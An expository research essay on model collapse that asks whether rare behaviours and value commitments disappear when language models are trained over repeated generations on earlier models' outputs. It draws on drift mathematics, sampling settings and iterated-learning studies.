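# Loss of rare behaviors when models are trained on earlier models' outputs

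## Training on earlier models' outputs and what makes a value rare

Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts a large body of text well. People used to write nearly all of that text, but a growing part of it now comes from earlier language models. Researchers have found that when models train on other models' output over repeated rounds, the uncommon parts of the original material tend to disappear first. They call the wider degradation model collapse. A separate field studies how languages change as one generation of speakers teaches the next, and its experiments suggest that material passed through a chain of learners becomes simpler and more regular. Both lines of work deal mostly with words, grammar and images, and neither settles what happens to a model's values, especially the finer ones that show up in very few conversations.

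### From random weights to an assistant

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a fairly standard sequence of training. A developer starts with a network whose parameters (its adjustable numbers, also known as weights) have random values, and feeds it up to trillions of tokens of text, a token being a word or a fragment of one. This stage is pretraining, and for a large commercial model it can take months. At each point in the text the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training changes the parameters so as to raise

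$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token that came next in the text, the terms behind the bar are the $k$ tokens before it, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. The sum is highest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If nine in ten documents that open a certain way go on to give a warning, the best-scoring network gives the warning a probability of 0.9 after that opening. What the network acquires, then, is a very large set of conditional habits: after this, usually that.

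Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant, because it hasn't yet been trained to answer a question instead of, say, adding more questions. So developers finetune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of example conversations, often for only minutes or hours. They then usually tune it on judgments about which of several answers is better. Much of what users would recognize as an assistant's character forms in these last stages. But the base model already has leanings before they begin. Those leanings are part of what statisticians call a prior, meaning whatever a learner favors before it has seen the data at hand.

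### Three routes for model-written text

Distillation is the most deliberate way to train on an earlier model's outputs. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers usually want a smaller and cheaper model that keeps most of the teacher's ability. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) describes the practice as common even in the pretraining of small models.

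How much of the teacher's behavior the student learns depends on what it trains on. A developer with full access to the teacher can use its probabilities, so a continuation to which the teacher gives 1% enters the student's target as 1% every time. If the developer can get only text from the teacher, each example contains one sampled continuation and no information about the others the teacher could have produced. In this case, van Duijn and colleagues note, the distillation objective reduces to ordinary finetuning on the teacher's writing. The main experiments on repeated training use sampled text.

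Developers also have models write synthetic data, such as exercises, worked solutions and whole dialogues. In Self-Instruct, a technique that van Duijn and colleagues describe, a developer prompts a model with a small set of human-written instructions, and the model produces new tasks with inputs and answers. Developers then usually filter the result, dropping near-duplicates, incoherent passages and answers that a judging model scores low.

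The line between training on earlier models' outputs and distillation is blurry (the textbook treats distillation as a special case of generating synthetic data), but for rare values it matters a good deal who writes the questions. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) kept each dataset's original prompts (instructions, math problems and programming tasks) and replaced only the answers with the teacher's. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from having the teacher write both the question and the answer. With fixed prompts, the developer controls how often a situation comes up. When the teacher also writes the questions, a situation comes up only as often as the teacher happens to write about it, so an unusual one may never appear.

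The last route requires no deliberate choice, because developers pretrain on text scraped from the web, and a growing share of web pages is model-written. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from crawls between 2019 and 2026, ran detection software on them and corrected for the software's errors. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since. It is lowest, at 11.6%, on the small group of sites that the rest of the web links to most, and highest, at 27.5%, on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and clubs. These figures are shares of pages, and they count a page that a person wrote and a model polished the same as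 one that a model wrote outright. The share of model-written words in a finished training corpus could be quite different, especially because developers clean their corpora and weight them toward sources they trust.

### Generations, lineages and starting weights

A generation is one round in which a developer trains a model, wholly or partly, on outputs of the model before it. A chain of such models is a lineage. Real ancestry is more complicated than a single chain. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines models trained unintentionally on one another's text, so that one model may descend from several others built by different developers. Most research still studies a single chain because it is simple enough to analyze.

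Within a lineage of models, much depends on what happens to the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacement, where each new batch of model-written text replaces all earlier data, with accumulation, where each new batch is added to the earlier data.

```
REPLACEMENT
human text                    -> model 0 -> text 0
text 0                        -> model 1 -> text 1
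text 1                        -> model 2 -> text 2

ACCUMULATION
human text                    -> model 0 -> text 0
human text + text 0           -> model 1 -> text 1
human text + text 0 + text 1  -> model 2 -> text 2
```

If every batch is the same size, accumulation leaves model 10 with a corpus that is one-eleventh human text. Replacement leaves it with none. There are schemes in between, such as keeping the original human text and adding only the latest model's output, which *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) lists alongside the other two. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, write the general case as a weighted mixture:

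$$\text{next training set} = a \cdot \text{newest model's text} + b \cdot \text{previous round's data} + c \cdot \text{original data}$$

The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the shares of the three sources. They add up to 1 and may change from round to round. Replacement is the case $a = 1$. Under accumulation, $a$ shrinks every round because each new batch is added to a larger dataset.

A developer can pass on weights as well as data, by starting each new student from the previous student's parameters, or can start afresh each time. Experiments differ in which approach they use and in their results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained a newly initialized network in every round. Shumailov and colleagues restarted each cycle from OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, and finetuned it on the latest data. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*,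 tried both kinds of start in one of their set-ups, where they trained models to prefer one response over another. A trait planted at the beginning could grow stronger with each cycle when each student continued from the one before, but the growth mostly vanished when they restarted from the initial model every time.

With a fresh start, only the training data pass from teacher to student, so where the data don't show a behavior, the student does what the base model would have done. Pretraining a new base model for a new generation changes that default. It also appears to close a hidden channel that Cloud and colleagues discovered, through which a teacher's traits reached students by way of unrelated data such as number sequences. That channel worked only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. With a continued start, a behavior can persist in the weights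 through a round whose data contain no trace of it, but it can also erode, because further training tends to overwrite what earlier training put there (catastrophic forgetting).

### Rare choices and rare situations

A value commitment is a stable tendency to give weight to some consideration when it applies. This definition concerns only behavior, so using it doesn't require deciding whether a language model holds values in any richer sense. For instance, a model is committed to honesty if it regularly avoids false statements when they would be convenient.

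A value can appear rarely in a model's outputs for two reasons. The model may seldom act on it even in situations that call for it (a rare choice), or those situations may seldom arise (a rare situation), though the model may respond to them the same way nearly every time.

Consider an assistant that the members of a family share. One of them tells it something in confidence, another asks about it later, and the assistant does not pass it on. It keeps confidences as a rule. But it makes an exception when what it has heard suggests that a child is at risk, and then it alerts an adult who can help. Suppose that this situation arises in 1 of 20,000 conversations, and that the assistant then makes the exception 90% of the time. (The numbers are invented, but the shape is realistic: a firm rule, and a serious exception that hardly ever comes up.)

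The same assistant has a second behavior, which is a rare choice in a common situation. People ask it ordinary moral questions, such as whether to tell a friend a small lie to spare her feelings. It usually talks about the friend's feelings and about trust, but in 1% of its answers it also discusses what the habit of telling small lies does to the person who tells them.

The overall frequency of a behavior is how often its situation arises multiplied by how often the assistant responds that way when it does, and the two behaviors can have the same overall frequency. In 100,000 conversations, the child-at-risk case arises about 5 times, and the assistant makes the exception in 4 or 5 of them. If ordinary moral questions come up 450 times in the same conversations, the thought about habits also appears 4 or 5 times. But a student model trained on these conversations sees the exception in nearly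 every child-at-risk example, while about 445 of the 450 answers to ordinary moral questions leave out the thought about habits. Whether this difference protects the exception is disputed.

The distinction also depends on how finely one divides up situations. If the situation is "a child is at risk", the exception is the usual choice in a rare situation. If it is "a user has confided something", which might happen in 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations, the same 4 or 5 responses are a choice the assistant makes about 0.2% of the time. The training data doesn't label either description as the right one, so which one applies depends on how the student groups similar conversations, and that grouping comes partly from the base model.

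### Would the exception survive ten generations?

Suppose a developer trains a new assistant on the old one's conversations, then a third on the second's, and so on for ten generations, starting each time from a fresh base model. Conversations like these are private and would hardly ever reach a public web page, so the exception can reach later models only through the deliberate routes.

One could test the tenth model by giving it 1,000 conversations in which a child is at risk. If it makes the exception in about 900 of them, the commitment has been preserved. If it makes the exception only as often as the base model would without any such training, the commitment has been lost. The test also needs conversations with ordinary confidences, because an assistant that no longer kept any confidences would make the exception in all 1,000 cases despite having lost the general rule.

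Nobody appears to have run this test. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that the work on hidden transmission of traits covers a single round of distillation, and they suggest investigating whether the traits persist over several rounds. People draw four different expectations from related evidence. These conflict less than they seem to, since each rests on a different set-up.

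On the sampling view, the exception is likely to disappear early, because each generation trains on a finite sample of its predecessor's output and, as Shumailov and colleagues argue, low-probability events drop out of such samples first. The regularization view comes from the study of iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the behavior of someone who learned the same way. On this view, the exception gives way to the rule even if examples of it get through, because simpler, more easily learned patterns survive the passage from learner to learner, as *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reports of simulated languages. On the original-data view, the loss happens because old data is discarded, and a developer who keeps the original data and adds to it, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues did, can avoid it. On the persistence view, traits are lost less easily than words.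 Roe and colleagues found that a trait they had planted in a model could hold roughly steady through at least twenty rounds of finetuning on the model's own outputs, provided that each round had enough examples.

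## The case that rare behaviors disappear through sampling

A finite sample of a model's outputs may contain no examples of a behavior the model rarely shows. A model trained on that sample can then lose the behavior without any mistake in training or decision to remove it. The important question is how fast such losses add up over successive models.

### The 2024 argument

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) gave model collapse its name, and most later work starts from the version published in *Nature* in 2024 (Shumailov and colleagues). The researchers attribute collapse to three kinds of error that compound over generations. Statistical approximation error, which they treat as the main cause, arises because samples are finite, so in every round there is some chance that an item doesn't appear. It would vanish if samples were infinitely large. Functional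 expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, which may favor some solutions even with endless data and a big enough network. These errors can offset or amplify each other. For example, a more flexible network may smooth over the accidents of a sample or copy them.

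They also distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tail (the low-probability part of the distribution), from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and often has far less variety. Only the early stage matters much for rare values, because no developer would release a model that is visibly broken by late collapse, but a model that has lost a few rare habits can still be fluent and useful.

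To isolate the effect of sampling, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a list of possible items, each with its own probability, and assume that every new model perfectly copies the frequencies in its training data. In a sample of $M$ draws, any item with a probability below $1/M$ appears less than once on average. They illustrate this with two distributions whose tails differ a great deal. Once everything with a probability below $1/M$ is gone, the two look the same, so the sample can't be used to tell them apart.

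In this idealized setting the loss is permanent. An item missing from one sample gets probability zero in the next model, so it never appears in a later sample. The lineage is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Its only absorbing states, which it can enter but never leave, are those in which every output is the same item. Given enough generations, the lineage is certain to end in one of them. The chance that a particular item is the sole survivor equals its original frequency $q$, so the chance that it eventually disappears is $1-q$, or 99.995% for an item that starts at 1 in 20,000. These probabilities don't indicate how long the loss takes, which could be ten generations or ten million.

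They then tried it on a real language model. They finetuned OPT-125m on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and measured perplexity, or how badly the model predicts a text, on text held back from training. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens at every step. Finetuning on the human text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Next they split the training set into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens after each block, and finetuned the next generation on the result. They continued to generation 9 and repeated the whole experiment five times. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in models trained on generated text with no original data. When each round kept a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor. By generation 9, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits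 with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the sampling argument than its fame suggests. Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step, so it deliberately discards unlikely text instead of sampling randomly from the model. The prompts also came from the human-written data in every round, and average perplexity doesn't show which items went missing. The 2023 paper reports only early signs of collapse in finetuned models.

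### How fast an item disappears

Suppose that an item has probability $p$ and that the developer collects $n$ independent samples. Each sample misses the item with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all of them miss it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The approximation is very close when $p$ is small, so the chance of a complete miss depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number of copies in the sample. That chance is 37% with 1 expected copy and under 1% with 5.

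The shared family assistant from the previous section keeps confidences but alerts an adult when a child seems to be at risk. Suppose the developer has it write both sides of the conversations used to train the next model, with no outside prompts, and a child is at risk in 1 of every 20,000. A training set of 50,000 conversations would then contain 2.5 such cases on average, with about an 8% chance of containing none.

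One can't simply repeat that 8% for ten generations, because the number of cases changes along the way. If the first sample happens to include a single case, the next model produces such cases at a rate of 1 in 50,000, and the chance of a miss in the next round is 37%. If the first sample includes six, the next miss is very unlikely. Geneticists have a standard description of this kind of process, the Wright-Fisher model. Imagine a population of fixed size that replaces itself all at once. Each newcomer copies the gene variant of a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, and no variant has any advantage. If $K_t$ of the $n$ members carry a variant now, the number who carry it next is a random draw:

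$$K_{t+1} \sim \text{Binomial}(n,\; K_t/n)$$

When each model is trained on the previous model's outputs, the number of examples of a rare behavior stays the same on average. In any one series of models, it rises and falls by chance, and if it reaches zero it stays there. Biologists call this neutral drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares it to the way rare surnames die out in small villages.

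Several researchers have independently drawn the parallel between genetic drift and language models. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compared words to gene variants. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved that the parallel is exact for the simplest kind of language model, one that stores only word frequencies and retrains each time only on its own output. Gilestro obtained the same process in a model whose items can represent facts, capabilities or modes of behavior.

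Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long an item lasts. If $\lambda$ is the expected number of copies in the first sample, the chance that the item has disappeared by generation $k$ is

$$e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

Here $g_k$ is the chance that a single copy in the first sample still has descendants in the sample of generation $k$. One copy leads to one copy on average in the next round, and to at least one with a probability of 63%, so $g_2$ is 0.63. By the tenth generation $g_k$ has fallen to 0.17. The formula is exact when the size of each sample varies randomly around $n$ in a certain way, and very close for a fixed size as long as the item is rare. For an item with a frequency of 1 in 20,000 it gives these chances of loss:

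| Conversations per generation | Expected copies | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2.5 | 8% | 21% | 46% | 65% | 80% |
| 500,000 | 25 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 1.3% | 10% |

With ten times as much data, the behavior is unlikely to disappear within ten generations. The time it takes to disappear grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies in the starting data, so more data delays the loss without ruling it out.

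Suresh and colleagues find their result reassuring, and it is for most of what a model has learned. In a test on Wikipedia text with a million tokens per generation, their bounds also held for models that take several preceding words into account. A word with a thousand copies in the first sample is practically certain to last a hundred generations. Collapse to a single item would take a number of generations comparable to the number of samples. The risk is mainly to items that start with a handful of copies, which can disappear within a few generations.

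Because drift is neutral, the average frequency of the child-at-risk case across many lineages doesn't fall. 65% of lineages lose it, but the 35% that keep it end up with an average of about seven cases instead of 2.5. Companies that followed the same recipe could end up with assistants that differ on this point by chance alone.

An overall measure of variety would hardly change as rare behaviors disappear. Gilestro uses the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ, which under drift is multiplied by $1 - 1/n$ each generation. With $n$ = 50,000 conversations per generation, this probability is still at 99.98% of its starting value after ten generations, by which time the child-at-risk case has more likely than not disappeared.

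These figures assume that each generation's data replaces the last, in batches of equal size. Ott (2025) showed in *Context Collapse* that simple statistical models collapse unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data stays available.

### Whether trained models copy frequencies

The calculation also assumes that the student reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly. Riis showed that in theory it would, given enough text and a flexible enough design. But real training has limited data and time, so the assumption needs testing.

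The sampling explanation holds well for simple models. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained word trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and on *Moby-Dick*. Each generation trained on 30,000 tokens from its predecessor. After twelve generations, the training text retained 20% of its original rare words in the Darwin lineage and 18% in the Melville lineage. Drift predicted both figures to within a percentage point from the word frequencies alone, with no adjustable parameters.

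Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, restarting from the pretrained weights in each generation and letting the model write without human text as prompts. After ten generations the lineage kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% predicted under drift. It lost slightly more than predicted in the first generation, then much less afterward. The likely explanation is that every new student starts from the pretrained weights, which retain rare words that the training data no longer supplies, much like steady immigration in the genetic model.

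Not every network loses items at the rate drift predicts. Gilestro found that two kinds of sequence-generating network lost them more slowly, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image-generating network concentrated on its most common outputs and lost items faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. A small network that Le trained from scratch to write letter by letter kept 4% of its rare words after six generations, mostly because it misspelled them.

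An item missing from one sample can come back if the student's starting weights or its tendency to generalize give that item some probability. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) therefore forecasts the chance that coverage of the rare items falls below a chosen share, rather than permanent extinction, and allows for recovery between rounds. But Gilestro warns that counting surviving items overstates how well a network that spreads probability this way preserves the original distribution, because it can keep every item in the wrong proportions and also keeps spurious ones.

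Le ran two further experiments that test the model itself, not just the words in its training text. In the first, OPT-125m trained on scientific abstracts that people had written after its pretraining, with 30% fresh human text in each round. Compared with a model trained only on human text, it predicted rare words worse by 0.48 on a logarithmic scale and frequent words worse by 0.21. The second tested facts about 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities, with some people mentioned hundreds of times and others about once. A lineage that restarted from the pretrained weights and got 10% fresh text per round named the right city for 11% of the people, compared with 55% for a lineage trained entirely on fresh text. Because the people were fictional, restarting from the pretrained weights could not restore these facts. This experiment is closer to the case of a commitment that a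 developer added in finetuning, since the base model never had that either.

### Low temperature and nucleus sampling

Drift is what happens when developers draw from a model's probabilities as they stand. Often they don't. Most systems for generating text let the developer set a temperature $\tau$, which changes the probability of each possible next token from $p_i$ to

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

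Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones rarer. Developers use low temperatures because the output is tidier and contains fewer errors.

Consider the assistant's other behavior, the remark about the habit of telling small lies that appears in 1% of its answers to ordinary moral questions. Simplify this to a single choice between two openings, one with a probability of 99% and the other of 1%. At a temperature of 0.9, which is hardly extreme, the rarer opening appears in 0.6% of the training answers. A student that copies the frequencies exactly has a true rate of 0.6%, and when the developer samples from it at the same temperature the rate drops again, to about 0.34%. After ten generations it is around 2 in a million. (The real choice would spread over many tokens, so the exact numbers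 would differ.)

Drift leaves the average frequency of a rare choice unchanged, and a larger sample slows it down. Low temperature instead makes the rare choice less frequent in every round, and a larger sample only reproduces the lowered frequency more precisely. Low temperature also makes the openings the model already prefers more common, so the same setting that removes the remark about habits would make the assistant's usual answers more uniform.

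Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, has a stronger effect. At each step, it samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.9. In the example, the common opening alone exceeds the threshold, so the rare one is never sampled and disappears in the first generation, however many answers the developer collects. The rare opening could appear only if the model spread its probability across many openings, so that the set included less probable ones.

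In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) explain these effects with one theory. They assume that items follow a power law, as words do, with the $i$-th most common item having a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. A sample of $T_0$ items then contains roughly only the $T_0^{1/\beta}$ most common ones. With $\beta = 1.5$ and 100,000 samples, that is about 2,000 items. Nucleus sampling cuts off the tail in a similar way, and lower temperature thins it. They suggest that the items can also be skills, based on the hypothesis that a model's abilities consist of many separate skills that come up at different rates.

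From this they derive how the error of a model grows with its ancestry. Where the data passes through $n$ generations, each trained on $T_0$ samples, and the final model trains on $T$ samples, the error scales as

$$T^{-c} + n\,T_0^{-c}, \qquad c = 1 - 1/\beta$$

A developer can shrink the first term by collecting more text from the latest model. This doesn't change the second term, because the latest model's output doesn't contain the behaviors that earlier generations dropped. The smallest sample in a lineage's history causes most of the loss, and developers can't reverse that loss in a later generation by collecting more text from the same source.

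Their experiments broadly agree with this. They trained a network to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task where networks learn new divisors in sudden bursts. A second network trained on the first one's answers failed to learn some of the divisors that a network trained on correct answers mastered. They also finetuned Llama2-7B, a much larger language model from Meta, on about 2.2 million passages of Wikipedia text. In each round, the model received the first 96 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 32, with a nucleus threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9. The first generation of synthetic text still helped somewhat in training the next model, but the second helped much less. Because the experiment combined both settings with finite samples, it can't show how much each contributed to the decline.

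### A recent test on medical questions

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, examined what happens to specific content. They finetuned two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, to answer questions about medical research using a supplied passage. The first generation trained on 5,000 human-written answers, and each of the next three trained on the previous generation's answers to the same questions. For comparison, a second lineage trained on the human answers every time, since repeated finetuning can change a model even when the data is sound.

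Each generation answered 1,000 expert-labeled test questions. One score, F1, combines the share of diseases and chemicals in the reference answer that the model names (recall) with the share of those it names that are in the reference answer (precision). Another score is the share of diseases and chemicals in the model's answer that appear in the supplied passage. The table gives the change from the first model to the fourth, averaged over two runs.

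| Change over four generations | 0.5B, own answers | 0.5B, human answers | 3B, own answers | 3B, human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases (F1) | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.13 | +0.01 |
| Chemicals (F1) | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| Share found in the passage | −0.16 | +0.05 | −0.24 | +0.09 |
| Answer length in words | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.2 | −4.6 |

The larger model's answers grew from about 42 words to 60 while becoming less accurate about specifics. They didn't become more repetitive, but Bhandari and Lingthep's settings forbade repeating any three-token sequence, so this usual sign of collapse couldn't have appeared. The decline was greater in the larger model, but two models from one family, with two runs of each, are too few to establish a trend.

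The study supports only part of the sampling argument. The questions stayed the same, so no situation could drop out of the data. Bhandari and Lingthep also generated the answers greedily, always taking the most probable next token, which is the limit as temperature approaches zero, so the answers could not drift through random sampling. That leaves the pull toward the most probable wording and each student's own errors, which its successors then learned. Each generation also started from the previous one's finetuned weights, so it could build on earlier mistakes. The scores count a disease as missing if the answer uses a synonym or a different spelling, and Bhandari and Lingthep didn't check whether rare diseases disappeared before common ones. Even so, the answers lost specific details over three rounds of imitation while getting longer.

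### From rare words to rare values

These papers measure words, facts, names, images and arithmetic. None of them tests whether rare values disappear in the same way, so that conclusion is an inference. Shumailov and colleagues come closest when they note that low-probability events often concern marginalized groups, so a model's ability to represent those events matters for fairness.

The inference is strongest when a value shows up in a distinct, rarely used response. The remark about habits is one example, a rare continuation of a common question. Any procedure that makes rare continuations less frequent will also make this remark less frequent, unless something else in the model or its data keeps producing it.

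Examples of the child-at-risk exception are hard to count. A sample either contains a word or doesn't, but the exception is a pattern across conversations that share few words. A student might pick it up partly from conversations in which no one confides anything, such as those where the assistant takes a worry about a child's safety seriously. In that case the lineage has more than 2.5 relevant examples per generation, and the formula overstates the risk. But general concern for children doesn't include the instruction to break a confidence, and the student may lose the connection between them. Riis found something comparable in his simple text models, which often first lost the longer context that had made a phrase appear, while keeping the words themselves. The models then fell back on shorter contexts and produced fluent but more generic prose. Similarly, an assistant could keep confidences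 and care about children but no longer connect the two when a child is at risk.

The 8% and 65% figures also apply only if the old model writes the prompts. A developer who keeps child-at-risk conversations among the prompts in every round avoids that part of the risk.

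## The case that repeated learning turns exceptions into rules

The sampling argument assumes that a student reproduces the frequencies in its training data, so a behavior disappears only if no examples of it reach the student. But real learners also have to handle cases their examples don't cover, and they fill those gaps with whatever they already favor. Linguists and cognitive scientists have spent about twenty-five years studying iterated learning, in which this gap-filling repeats from learner to learner. Its best-known result is regularization, in which exceptions and unpredictable variation give way to general rules. (In machine learning, "regularization" instead refers to techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely.) If language models resemble the learners in this research, a lineage could lose an exception even while examples of it remain in the training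 data.

### Why rules pass through a bottleneck

*An iterated learning model of language change* (Bunyan, Bullock and Houghton, 2024) simulates a language as a table that pairs meanings with signals, both written as strings of zeros and ones. Strings of eight digits give 256 meanings. A tutor picks some of these at random and shows the signal for each to a pupil, a small neural network that starts with no knowledge of the language. Once trained, the pupil becomes the tutor of a new pupil and has to express a new random selection of meanings, including some it never saw expressed. The limited set of examples is called the transmission bottleneck.

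In an arbitrary language, nothing about a meaning indicates its signal, so any signal the pupil never saw is lost, and the pupil will produce something else in its place. If each digit of the meaning instead fixes one digit of the signal, the pupil can work out the whole table from part of it. Arbitrary pairings therefore keep changing from tutor to tutor, while regular ones tend to stay. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) describes linguistic structure as the language's adaptation to a narrow bottleneck.

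Bunyan and colleagues report that the language never settles if the bottleneck is too narrow, meaning the pupil sees too few examples. If the pupil sees too many, the language can stay arbitrary, presumably because the pupil can learn each pairing separately without a rule. The number of examples that works grows only in proportion to the length of the strings, although each extra digit doubles the number of meanings.

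An exception is a small, arbitrary irregularity in an otherwise regular language. A pupil can learn the rule from every example that follows it, but can learn the exception only from examples of that exception.

### Why chains of learners end at their prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up. Their learners are Bayesian, which means that each one begins with a probability for every hypothesis $h$ it might adopt (its prior) and revises it in light of the data $d$:

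$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior more as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis than as a belief. The prior reflects everything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to adopt, including memory limits, experience in other areas and the biases of the learning procedure.

Suppose that each learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, then produces data for the next learner. Imagine that at some point in the chain the learners' hypotheses happen to follow the prior exactly. The data they produce then has the overall distribution $P(d)$, and the chance that the next learner adopts $h$ is

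$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

So a chain that has reached the prior stays there. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, standard Markov chain theory guarantees that the chain will reach the prior from any starting point. The original data enters the chain only once, while the prior acts at every step. The amount of data each learner receives affects how fast the chain reaches the prior, but not where it ends up.

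The endpoint is a probability distribution over hypotheses across many lineages. A single lineage follows one hypothesis at a time and occasionally switches, spending more time on the hypotheses its learners favor. The proof also requires that all learners have the same prior, which is roughly true when a developer restarts from the same base model in every generation.

Learners may instead always choose the most likely hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish found no equally simple result for these learners, because the outcome depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as on the prior. This way of learning can suppress whatever the prior disfavors much more strongly.

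### A rule and its exception

Suppose each learner chooses between two hypotheses about how to behave, "rule only" and "rule plus exception", with priors of 0.9 and 0.1. The hypotheses differ only in one kind of situation, which makes up 2% of examples. Each learner sees 50 examples, and for now we assume nobody makes errors, so a single example of that situation is enough to identify the correct one. The chance that a learner sees none is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%.

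A learner who sees no relevant example is left with the prior. If it picks at random, it adopts the exception one time in ten. The exception therefore survives one generation with a probability of $0.636 + 0.364 \times 0.1 = 0.67$. A lineage that has lost it can also regain it, though only with a probability of 0.036 per generation. Working through the chain gives the chance that a lineage that began with the exception has it after $t$ generations:

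$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.636^{\,t}$$

Learners who always choose the most likely hypothesis adopt the rule whenever they see no relevant example, so a lost exception never returns. The chance that the exception survives $t$ generations is therefore $0.636^{\,t}$.

| Chance that the lineage has the exception | 1 generation | 2 | 5 | 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 examples, learners pick in proportion | 67% | 46% | 19% | 11% | 10% |
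| 50 examples, learners pick the likeliest | 64% | 40% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 500 examples, learners pick in proportion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10% |

After ten generations at 50 examples, the lineage's starting point hardly matters. Among learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis, a nine-to-one preference for the plain rule has become a near certainty. With 500 examples, a learner almost always sees enough to decide, so the exception is safe for practical purposes. The long-run figure is still 10%, but a lineage would take about 17,000 generations to get halfway there.

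Griffiths and Kalish include errors in their two-language example. Suppose that learners of either kind give the wrong response in 10% of the relevant cases. One example of the exception could then be a slip by a rule-only teacher, and it leaves the learner exactly undecided, because the prior favors the rule by nine to one and the example favors the exception by nine to one. A second example, with none pointing the other way, makes the learner 90% confident in the exception. In a sample of 50, the chance of getting two or more relevant cases is only 26%. The exception now survives one generation with a probability of 41% instead of 67%, and three generations with a probability of 14%. Even with 500 examples, about one lineage in ten will have lost the exception after ten generations. The sampling account does not explain losses in which learners receive examples of the exception but discount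 them.

The model is also more favorable to the exception than drift is, because the share of relevant situations stays at 2% whatever the learners believe, so a run of bad luck in one generation doesn't reduce the examples in the next. Suppose real users supply the shared family assistant's 50,000 conversations, a child is at risk as rarely as before, and the priors are again 0.9 and 0.1. Without errors, the assistant would still have the exception after ten generations in 48% of lineages, compared with 35% under the drift calculation.

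Everything depends on the prior, and it would be easy to forget that 0.9 and 0.1 are invented numbers.

When the base model instead leans toward the exception, a lineage that starts with the plain rule acquires the exception within ten generations 89% of the time.

### What people do in the same position

Chains of human learners behave much as the mathematics predicts. In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) showed thirty students six unfamiliar objects, ten times each, with one of two invented names each time. The names were split five to five for one object, four to six for another, and so on down to none and ten. The students then chose a name for each object ten times. On average, their choices matched what they had seen quite closely. A name that had appeared once in ten was chosen 0.9 times, and one that had appeared four times was chosen 4.7 times.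 Only six of the thirty used a single name for each object throughout. On its own, this experiment suggests that people reproduce variation fairly faithfully.

Reali and Griffiths then ran the same task as a chain. Fifty students formed ten "families" of five generations, and each student learned from the choices of the one before. By the fourth generation, every object in every family had only one name.

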